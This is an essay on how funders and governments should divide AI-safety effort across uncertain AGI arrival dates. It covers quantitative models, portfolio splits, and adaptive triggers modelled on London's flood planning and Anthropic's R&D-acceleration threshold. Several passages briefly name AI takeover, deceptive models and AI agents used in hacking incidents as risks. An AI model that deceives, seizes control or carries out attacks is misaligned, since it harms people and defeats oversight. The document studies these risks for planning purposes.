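Cotton-Barratt compared arrival dates, whereas Ord's essay compared kinds of work. He started from the fact that many people will be able to prepare for AI that comes in 40 years, but only people working now can prepare for AI that comes in five. If extra work does less good the more has already been done, this favours preparing for early arrival, even though almost everyone in 2015 thought early arrival less likely.

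Cotton-Barratt's models compare AI within 20 years ("early" here) with AI 20 to 70 years away ("late"). Both start from the same product:

value of extra work = chance of facing the problem × chance that the extra work solves it

To estimate the last term, Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to the nearest factor of ten. It might take 100 researcher-years, or 1,000, or 10,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years then adds about the same chance of success as going from 1,000 to 10,000, a pattern economists call logarithmic returns. The chance added by one extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total, so an extra year adds ten times as much on a problem that will receive 100 researcher-years as on one that will receive 1,000.

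The direct-value model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work other people do later. Dividing the value of early-arrival work by that of late-arrival work gives three ratios:

early ÷ late = (chance of early ÷ chance of late) × (present usefulness of early work ÷ that of late work) × (total resources for late ÷ total resources for early)

Present usefulness allows for nearsightedness. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the medians were 0.22 for the probabilities, 1.5 for usefulness and 10 for resources:

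0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

An extra year of early-arrival work was therefore worth about 3.3 times as much as a year of late-arrival work.

The growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. If the effort on a problem grows exponentially, someone who raises the total so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher for good. With logarithmic returns, that 1% adds the same chance of success whether the deadline comes in 10 years or 60. What counts is how easily one person can raise the total by 1%, which depends on how little work people have done so far:

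early ÷ late = (chance of early ÷ chance of late) × (past work on late ÷ past work on early)

The median estimate for past work was 3, which gives a ratio of 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Late-arrival work was therefore worth about 1.5 times (1 / 0.66) as much as early-arrival work.

Cotton-Barratt was reluctant to take either model at face value and expected the truth to lie between them. The more lasting conclusion is that neither kind of work is hundreds of times more valuable than the other, so an unusually good project of one kind is often better than a typical project of the other. The models also suggest that people preparing for a late arrival should choose work that gets other people involved.

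### The same models with 2026 probabilities

Without the assumption that AGI comes before 2100, the expert panel's forecast implies about a 33% chance of AGI in the next 20 years and 47% in the rest of the century. That makes the first ratio 0.7 (33/47), which is three times the 2015 median but still inside the range of 0.17 to 1.7 that the institute's researchers gave. The table leaves the other 2015 inputs unchanged.

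| Probabilities used | Direct-value model, early ÷ late | Growth model, early ÷ late |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 median (0.22) | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 2026 expert panel (0.7) | About 10 | About 2 |

Under both models, more effort should now go to preparing for an early arrival than for a late one. The difference would be much larger with Kokotajlo's forecast, since he considers arrival in the next 20 years at least five times as likely as arrival later.

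The other inputs are also 11 years old, and they have probably moved in different directions. Present usefulness should have risen for early-arrival work, because people can now experiment on systems much like the ones they are worried about, which nobody could do in 2015. The ratio of past work has probably fallen, because much of the safety research since then has been early-arrival work on existing language models. If the two problems have now received equal amounts of work, the growth model gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and favours late-arrival work again, by about 1.4 to 1.

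The ratio of total resources may be higher or lower than it seemed in 2015. AI companies and governments now spend far more on the early problem than people expected then, which lowers the ratio. But if AI comes late, increasingly capable AI systems may have been doing safety research for decades, which raises it. With the panel's probabilities and a usefulness of 1.5, the direct-value model favours early-arrival work unless the early problem will receive at least slightly more total work than the late one. That seems unlikely, so the direct-value result is more robust than the growth result.

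Even in 2015, the estimates rested on little evidence. Five people gave figures for each of these inputs without discussing them, and their answers for resources ranged from 1.4 to 30. Combining the panel's probabilities with the lowest figures for usefulness and resources gives 0.5, which favours late-arrival work, while using the highest figures gives 63, which favours early-arrival work.

"Early" in these models means within twenty years, or by December 2046, which is after Erdil's date for the automation of all remote work. A 15-year project begun in January would finish with almost five years of that period left. The rerun is therefore a reason to prepare for AI that arrives before the late 2040s, but it doesn't show whether quick projects or slow ones are the better way to do so.

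### How fast to spend the money

A funder also has to decide how much to keep for later. Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled this decision in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagining a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on gaining influence over the people developing AI, then invests the rest. The aim is to find the spending schedule that gives AGI the best chance of going well, averaged over the dates when it might arrive.

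The answer depends on several assumptions. Returns diminish steeply, so doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Influence halves in just under three years unless the funder renews it, and it becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a great deal, then little again.

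The table shows the share of its money that the funder should have spent each year, on average, from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Actual spending at the time was at most 3% a year. The recommended rate is higher in all nine cases, including those with a median of 2050. For a hard problem, the best plan is to spend fastest if AGI is close, because money left unspent when it arrives is mostly wasted. If AGI is far off, it is better to save until the funder can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

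The model's inputs went out of date almost at once. Cook and Corlouer published on 24 October 2022 and estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement, which supplied much of the money for AI safety, had $32.3 billion. That included the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within three weeks. Under the model, a funder with much less money should save more at first to reach the steep part of the curve later. But investments in AI companies have since made some safety donors rich.

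More seriously, the model largely ignores research that the funder doesn't pay for. Cook and Corlouer expect this to be its biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines, since universities and governments could do most of the research by 2050. Spending also can't delay AGI in the model. Some of the model's roughly 40 inputs got only five minutes' thought, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. The conclusion that funders were spending too slowly is firmer, because it held when the money was assumed to grow more slowly.

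If the funder gets a year's warning that AGI is coming and can spend a fifth of its remaining money in that year, the outcome is 56% better, by the model's measure, than with no warning. Surprisingly, the prospect of a warning also made it best to spend faster beforehand rather than hold more in reserve.

### Leverage in 2027, 2035 and 2045

In a January 2026 note, Forethought examined the common claim that effort does the most good if AI comes very soon. It compared three dates for the full automation of AI research and development, without considering how likely each was.

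The value of work to prevent an AI takeover is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. Much of the usual argument leaves out the second factor. If humanity keeps control of AI but 20 people then seize power permanently, preventing the takeover was worth much less.

Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated this second part by multiplying four probabilities: that a tiny group doesn't seize control, that no other catastrophe intervenes, that people with good enough values have power, and that they reflect and bargain well enough to act on those values. For 2035, Mia's figures were 80% × 96% × 65% × 55%, which gives 27%.

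| AI research automated by the end of | Who probably leads | The world at the time | Value, Mia | Value, Will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A current American front-runner | Much like today, with no binding international agreements | 21% | 4.4% |
| 2035 | Probably the US, possibly China | A decade's experience of today's AI | 27% | 6.8% |
| 2045 | The US or China, about equally likely | AI throughout the economy, slower progress after automation | 14% | 4.3% |

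The published figures for Mia's 2045 case actually multiply to 16%. This lowers the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75%, but the order stays the same.

Both contributors rated 2035 highest, because an arrival in 2027 leaves little time to prevent a seizure of power, and by 2045 an authoritarian government is more likely to be leading. The ranking depends heavily on this second judgement. Will put the risk of extreme concentration of power at 50% if China leads and 10–20% if the United States does, so a reader who thinks the American risk is higher would rate 2045 less harshly. Both admitted they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, and thought the important thing was to remember to count the value of the future at all.

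Their figures still give a usable test. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI comes in 2035 should focus on 2027 only if they could cut the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI comes then. Forethought considered it plausible that experienced researchers and policy staff could meet this test. If AI comes soon, skilled people are scarcer than money, and experienced people can start at once.

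Funders face the opposite problem. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, because new organisations need time to hire and train staff. Over ten years, those organisations can grow gradually. A slower transition might also let funders pay for large numbers of AI researchers that people can still control, and they could spend far more on these than on human staff. The note therefore suggested that funders focus on 2035.

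Forethought gave a third answer for people trying to improve the long-run future, for example by preventing coups or helping the public to reason well. It recommended, tentatively, that they plan for dates like 2045. Their work is useful only if AI doesn't take over, and Forethought thought a takeover less likely on longer timelines, since society would have longer to prepare and progress after automation would probably be slower. The recommendation was only tentative because Forethought was unsure whether these people could achieve more or less if transformative AI arrived later.

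Since January, the earliest scenario has become harder to plan for. The end of 2027 is now less than 13 months away, so a grant that takes six months to approve and a year to carry out would miss it. People already doing the work can still aim to finish by then, but funders choosing new projects mostly can't.

### Should most people plan for an early arrival?

In a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of the piece but argued that most people, or at least most of the skilled labour, should still focus on short timelines. One reason was that Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five.

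The rest of the case is that work on early scenarios has more leverage. These scenarios are more neglected and more dangerous, and a world much like today's is easier to plan for. People also think better about concrete, nearby problems. Greenblatt expected work aimed at an early arrival to remain useful if AI came late, and thought that in practice work aimed at a late arrival would be less useful if AI came early. For example, researchers might still learn something in 2045 from tests for deception in today's models, but a half-built treaty organisation would do little good in 2029.

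The difference in probabilities explains less of the dispute than one might expect. On Ord's forecast, a five-year project such as the book keeps 80% of its value. On Greenblatt's figures it keeps 50%, or somewhat more if transformative AI comes later than automated research. To match a quick project, a slow one would have to be 1.25 times as good on Ord's forecast and twice as good on Greenblatt's. Many pairs of projects differ by more than a factor of two.

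Whether work carries over matters at least as much. Suppose early-arrival work keeps 60% of its value if AI comes late, late-arrival work keeps 10% if AI comes early, and both are otherwise equally good. Someone who thinks early and late equally likely should value them like this:

early-arrival work = 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

late-arrival work = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 100% = 55%

If the chance of an early arrival is 20%, the figures become 68% and 82%, and late-arrival work is the better choice. Nobody has measured how well either kind of work carries over, so people mostly estimate this from experience in their own field.

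One reader of Ord's essay doubted that work aimed at an early arrival is so harmless if AI comes late. The reader thought AI companies had used the belief that AI is coming soon to justify building it themselves, and so had brought the danger closer. Another reader argued that even people worried about AI are hedging badly against an early arrival, because they do too little to delay AI and write research reports on problems other than alignment without asking how anyone would solve those problems in a few years.

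A third reader used Kokotajlo's forecast to argue that a 20-year project is unlikely to have any effect. That follows from the forecast, but a large enough payoff could still justify such a project.

In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview for 80,000 Hours, Ord accepts that work aimed at early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and thinks governments do far too little of it. But Ord objects to telling everyone to choose projects that produce results almost immediately. The risk that AI comes first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but that hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as a quicker one. Ord's candidates for such longer projects include international treaties, alternatives to current alignment methods, and institutions for a world with little work left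 for people.

Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoid work aimed at AI arriving early because they will probably look foolish when it doesn't. Ord suspects that people avoid slow projects because they dread AI making years of their effort pointless. Neither feeling is evidence about which kind of work was the better choice at the time.

In the interview, Ord also suggests how to act without settling the dispute. He imagines a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because it couldn't build defences within a year. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, so that it doesn't waste the ten years if it gets them. The same people needn't do both jobs. In Ord's view, the community as a whole should cover every plausible date, while each person does what they are best placed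 to do. Someone who can achieve something this year should carry on, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution shouldn't give it up because transformative AI might arrive first.

This is compatible with much of what Greenblatt wrote, since "most people" does not mean everyone. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the shared portfolio should be slow work.

### A portfolio for a small funder

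Ord has suggested a rule for dividing effort among research topics when AI may make some of today's work redundant. If returns are logarithmic, a topic with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get half as much work as an equally important topic that is certain to be needed, and a topic with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. Ord doubts that the chance often goes above 90%, because people outside AI companies may not have access to the best systems, for example, or may need the results before AI can produce them.

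The rule follows from the arithmetic in Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model. If an extra dollar does good in proportion to a topic's weight divided by the money it already gets, the best split is the one that makes money proportional to weight. It works just as well for projects that might finish too late:

weight = chance of being in time × importance if in time

share of the field's money = weight ÷ sum of all the weights

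Suppose three equally important kinds of work start in January 2027. Quick work needs two years, medium work five, and slow work 15. An equal-weight average of Kokotajlo's and the expert panel's forecasts gives them chances of about 74%, 57% and 37% of finishing in time, leaving out the roughly 10% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Dividing effort in proportion to these chances, which add up to 1.68, gives quick work 0.74 ÷ 1.68, or 44%.

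| Assumption | Quick work | Medium work | Slow work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel's forecast | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| Equal weights | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| Kokotajlo's forecast | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Equal weights, quick work twice as important | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| Equal weights, slow work twice as important | 36% | 28% | 36% |

Two people whose forecasts for AGI differ by decades would give slow work 14% and 27% of the money. The share depends more on how important slow work is relative to quick work, so a funder with limited time should spend more of it comparing projects and less refining the forecast.

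Suppose a small foundation has $8 million and uses the equal-weights row. That forecast gives AGI a 49% chance of arriving by 2039, so its median is about 2040. For that median, Cook and Corlouer's medium case suggests spending 12% a year, or roughly $1 million. This is probably on the low side, because 2040 was about 17 years away when they published and is 13 years away now. The 12% is also a rate for all donors combined. If the foundation thinks the others are spending too slowly, it should spend faster, since its own money hardly changes the total.

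The foundation could keep $100,000 of the first year's money for an opportunity or emergency that nobody has foreseen, then divide the remaining $900,000 by the shares in the table:

| Grant | Amount | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quick work | $400,000 | Experienced researchers who test current models for deception |
| Medium work | $300,000 | A prototype device for verifying what AI chips are doing |
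| Slow work | $200,000 | Planning an international inspectorate, starting with a register of AI chips |
| Reserve | $100,000 | Not yet committed |

These shares are targets for the whole field, so the foundation should adjust its grants for what others already fund. The good an extra dollar does is proportional to the target share divided by the actual share. If the field already spends 70% on quick work and 5% on slow work, an extra dollar does about seven times as much good in slow work. If the field instead spends 25% on quick work and 50% on slow work, an extra dollar does four times as much good in quick work. Ord suspects that the AI safety community leans too far towards an early arrival, but says it is hard to know everything people are working on. A few weeks of phone calls to other funders would be an easy form of course setting, and could change the foundation's choice more than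 any new forecast.

Small grants also have fixed costs. A $200,000 grant pays for one or two people for a year, which may be too little to start an institution. If three foundations of this size each followed the table's split, they would make nine modest grants. They could reach almost the same totals if one put all its grants into quick work, another put most of its money into medium work, and the third funded slow work along with whatever was left. The slow project would then have $600,000 from a single funder that understood it and could renew the grant, but all three foundations would have to agree on the split before any of them committed money.

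## Setting triggers for changing the plan

A funder can pay for the first stage of a slow project now and decide on the rest later. Those decisions can depend on triggers, which are observable events, agreed in advance, that start or change an action. Flood planners in London have worked this way since 2012. Their method also suits planning for AI, although AI may arrive with much less warning than sea-level rise.

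### How London plans for 2070

The Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river in east London, closes to keep storm tides out of the city. According to *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, by England's Environment Agency, it is expected to stop giving the required protection around 2070 because the sea is rising. The agency will choose by 2040 among seven options, which range from improving the present barrier to building a new one downstream, with locks for ships.

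The 2040 date applies the latest-start rule, with 30 years for approval, design and construction. The 2012 plan had put the decision in 2050, but the Environment Agency brought it forward to allow time for planning and approval, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The agency also raised the planning time for defences downstream of the barrier from 5 years to 10–15. Both changes came from better estimates of the lead time, so someone who watched only the sea level would have missed them.

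The plan sets the heights that walls and embankments must reach, and those heights stay the same even if the sea rises faster and the deadlines move. AI planners could copy this. A target of training inspectors before any company hands most of its research to AI is better than one of training them by 2035, which goes out of date whenever the forecasts change.

The Environment Agency checks the condition of the defences and other indicators every five years and rewrites the plan every ten, according to *Taking an adaptive approach*. Its ten-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), calls this method "adaptive pathways": several possible routes and a framework for switching between them.

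Keeping the routes open costs money. The Environment Agency doesn't know where a new barrier would stand, so it wants rights to the land for every option until it picks one. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole programme, including this land, at £16.2 billion by 2100. Some of the land will turn out to be unnecessary, but securing it is probably much cheaper than building the wrong barrier or finding in 2040 that houses cover the right site.

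The hydrologist Hannah Cloke thinks the agency is waiting too long. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, a repost of a press article, she criticises a "wait-and-see attitude" and notes that the present barrier took 31 years to plan and build after the flood of 1953. A decision in 2040 would leave 30 years. Arguments about whether and where to build took up much of the earlier period, and the agency means to settle those questions by 2040. But it has already had to add ten years to its lead time once, so Cloke's worry is reasonable.

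A planner can apply the method to other problems in four steps:

1. Find the condition in which the present arrangements stop working.
2. Estimate when that will happen, and subtract the lead time.
3. Choose a signal that should appear before the resulting date.
4. Name the person or body who must act on the signal.

The last step is easy to neglect. The agency's partners on the Thames told it that roles and responsibilities needed to be clearer, and the 2023 update had to specify who would deliver each part.

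### What should wait for a signal

Some AI work shouldn't wait for any trigger. In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues examine the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared is worse than preparing too soon. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, the government has only paid early for technical staff and testing equipment that it can use anyway.

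The case against preparing early is that money spent on speculative scenarios can't go to present problems. Badly designed early rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and slow to appear. The argument for preparing early also sets no clear limit on spending, since even a small chance of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any expense.

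Which side is right depends on the policy. A team that can test AI systems is useful whenever AGI arrives, while detailed rules written too early may not fit the AI that eventually appears. Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction. They recommend funding "robust" investments, such as technical expertise and forums for international coordination, whatever one believes about timelines. Other policies make sense only on certain timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI arrives early, or a wait-and-see approach to helping workers if it arrives late. Triggers are mainly useful for policies that depend on timelines.

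The right signal also depends on the policy:

| Policy | What should set the timing | What governments need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | What AI systems can do, even before release | Access to unreleased systems and people able to test them |
| Research, training and infrastructure | Nothing, since the work should continue throughout | Steady funding |
| Help for workers | Job losses, wages and productivity | Unemployment insurance and retraining schemes that can expand |

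A government can wait for job losses before it pays extra benefits, but Sarma and colleagues warn that the laws and administration behind those benefits take years to set up. Like the land beside the Thames, they have to be ready before anyone knows how much will be needed.

### How close AI is to two proposed triggers

Sarma and colleagues propose that planners revise any assumption that transformative AI will arrive late if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

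AI is close to the first trigger on one measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of tests with much longer tasks, which METR published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continues, AI will be able to finish two-week tasks in March 2027 and four-week tasks by the end of June.

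Planners need triggers they can measure, and until these tests appeared, nobody could have said reliably whether AI had met this one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the older tests, and two weeks of work is about 80 hours.

AI still does worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the results useful. Naam's much lower estimates for real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Someone who judged the trigger by Naam's figures would think it was far away.

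The second trigger depends just as much on how people measure it. The Decoder reported that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, which could count as automating most of the engineering. But Anthropic estimates that Claude *led* only 26% of research and development in August. At the pace of the previous six months, that share would pass 50% around February 2027.

A planner who adopts either trigger should therefore write down the measure as well as the event, for instance "a public model completes half of METR's 80-hour tasks". Anyone whose plan depends on the expert panel's 2050 date could also book a review now for the first half of 2027, since both triggers may be met by then.

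Reviews of AI need to be far more frequent than those on the Thames. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that AI had limited ability to carry out complex operations on its own in areas such as cybersecurity. By November, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express referred to several high-profile hacking incidents involving AI agents. The RAND team itself warns that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s.

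### Eight years of work and three years of warning

Suppose a safeguard takes eight years to put in place, the slow end of the estimate for security features in AI chips. The best available signal should appear three years before the safeguard is needed. If the safeguard is needed in 2040, the signal appears in 2037, and a government that starts work then will finish in 2045, five years late. The delay would be the same if the safeguard were needed in 2060. A better forecast of the signal's date would help only if the government acted on it instead of waiting for the signal.

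At least five years of work therefore have to come first. Officials also need time to notice the signal and agree on a response:

work needed before the signal = lead time − warning + time to notice and decide

If noticing and deciding take a year, the government has to do 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 years of the work without the trigger.

This is easier to justify if the early work is cheap. Suppose the safeguard costs $100 million, of which $10 million pays for six years of research, design and legal drafting, and $90 million pays for two years of manufacture and installation. The government could start the first stage in January 2027 and hold back the $90 million until the signal appears. The table compares this with the alternatives, using the expert panel's forecast of about a 14% chance of AGI by the start of 2035 and 80% by 2100.

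| Plan | Spent if no signal ever appears | Ready if AGI comes in 2040 | Chance of being in time this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the signal | Nothing | 2046 | 0% |
| Do everything now | $100 million | 2035 | 66% |
| Prepare now, build on the signal | $10 million | 2040 | 66% |

If the signal is perfect, splitting the work gives the same chance of success as doing everything now, and the government loses only a tenth as much if AGI never comes. But if officials miss or ignore the signal one time in four, the chance of success drops from 66% to about 50%. The government then has to decide whether avoiding that 16-point drop is worth paying the remaining $90 million up front. Overruns in the second stage would also make the safeguard late, so moving more of the work into the first stage is worthwhile if it can be done cheaply.

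Designs also go out of date while they wait. Paying a small team $1 million a year to keep them current would double the cost of the early stage over ten years.

Some projects are harder to divide. In the slow case for chip safeguards, replacing the old chips takes four of the eight years. The signal gives only three years' warning, so manufacturers would have to start selling the new chips a year before it appears.

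The same approach suits an agreement to pause AI development. Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, according to The Decoder. Governments would need working verification equipment to use that option with much confidence. Developing and testing prototypes is a relatively cheap first stage that doesn't commit anyone to a pause.

### When the signal comes too late

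Anthropic's safety policy includes a trigger for AI that dramatically speeds up the company's own research. One way to meet it is for the company to make two years' worth of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. The private version of its Risk Report implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic, however, leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November. If the models had crossed it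 by mid-July, the declaration came almost four months late.

Four months matters more for safeguards that take a long time to build than for those the company could switch on in a day. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic planned to have much better protection against theft, and monitoring of all its AI development, by the time it reached the line. RAND estimated that the strongest security would take five years, so a company that waited for this trigger before starting on it would be years behind.

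Such delays arise partly from relying on test scores, because a company has already done the research behind a model by the time anyone can test it. Anthropic avoided this problem by basing its November decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and Zinner notes that the company didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. A government that relied on such a trigger could require companies to show their forecasts to an independent evaluator in confidence.

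Faster signals can mislead in other ways. In informal polls and interviews reported by The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But METR estimated that the company's test scores were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before. These figures would have set off a trigger set at "researchers are ten times as productive" but not one set at "progress is three times as fast".

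A timely signal can still fail to reach the person who should act on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised on 5 November that the company would report within weeks on where it stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The declaration appeared five days later in an investor filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement. An official who had planned to act on this trigger could easily have missed it.

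### When people move the threshold

A company or government that is about to reach a threshold may be tempted to change it, though changes can also be improvements. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's previous report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. A threshold that covered this possibility would be better.

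Outsiders can't always tell whether a revised trigger is an improvement or an excuse, so whoever revises one should first state whether the old version has been met, then report on both versions for a year or two. It also helps to agree on a number beforehand. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that scores on Anthropic's biology tests keep rising without any indication of what score would count. Graders estimated that reproducing some of the test work without the newest model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but a reader can't tell whether the threshold is 20 days or 200.

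Sarma and colleagues also advise against "trip wires" that set off automatic action, because thresholds are hard to specify and the right response depends on circumstances. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They prefer to use indicators to organise regular assessment.

Their caution is sensible for expensive or irreversible steps, but a government that commits only to an assessment can easily keep postponing the decision. It could instead commit to deciding by a deadline. When the signal appears, a named minister would have 60 days to release the $90 million or publish reasons for refusing. Cheap steps, such as hiring more evaluators, could still start automatically.

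### Waiting for experts to agree

Sarma and colleagues think it isn't viable to wait for experts to agree before acting on a signal, as some officials will want to do, because the experts may disagree until events settle the question. A majority vote of LEAP's panellists that AGI exists would therefore be a poor trigger.

Experts can disagree about whether a threshold has been met even when it is written down and the data are recent. Zvi reports that after METR's assessment came out on 5 November, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model was below the threshold, but acknowledged uncertainty. The next day, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its expectations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October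 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who had seen it.

A planner doesn't need all the evaluators to agree that the threshold has been crossed. The trigger could be that two out of three named evaluators think it probably has been, or that any one of them gives it a 30% chance. The second rule would cause more false alarms, so it suits the early stage, where a mistake does little harm. The planner could hold back the $90 million until the first rule is met.

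The plan should also set a date for a decision even if no signal has appeared. London has to choose its flood defences by 2040 whether or not scientists agree on how fast the sea is rising. In the eight-year safeguard example, the early stage ends in January 2033. The plan could require the minister to decide then whether to build at once, keep the design team for another two years, or stop.
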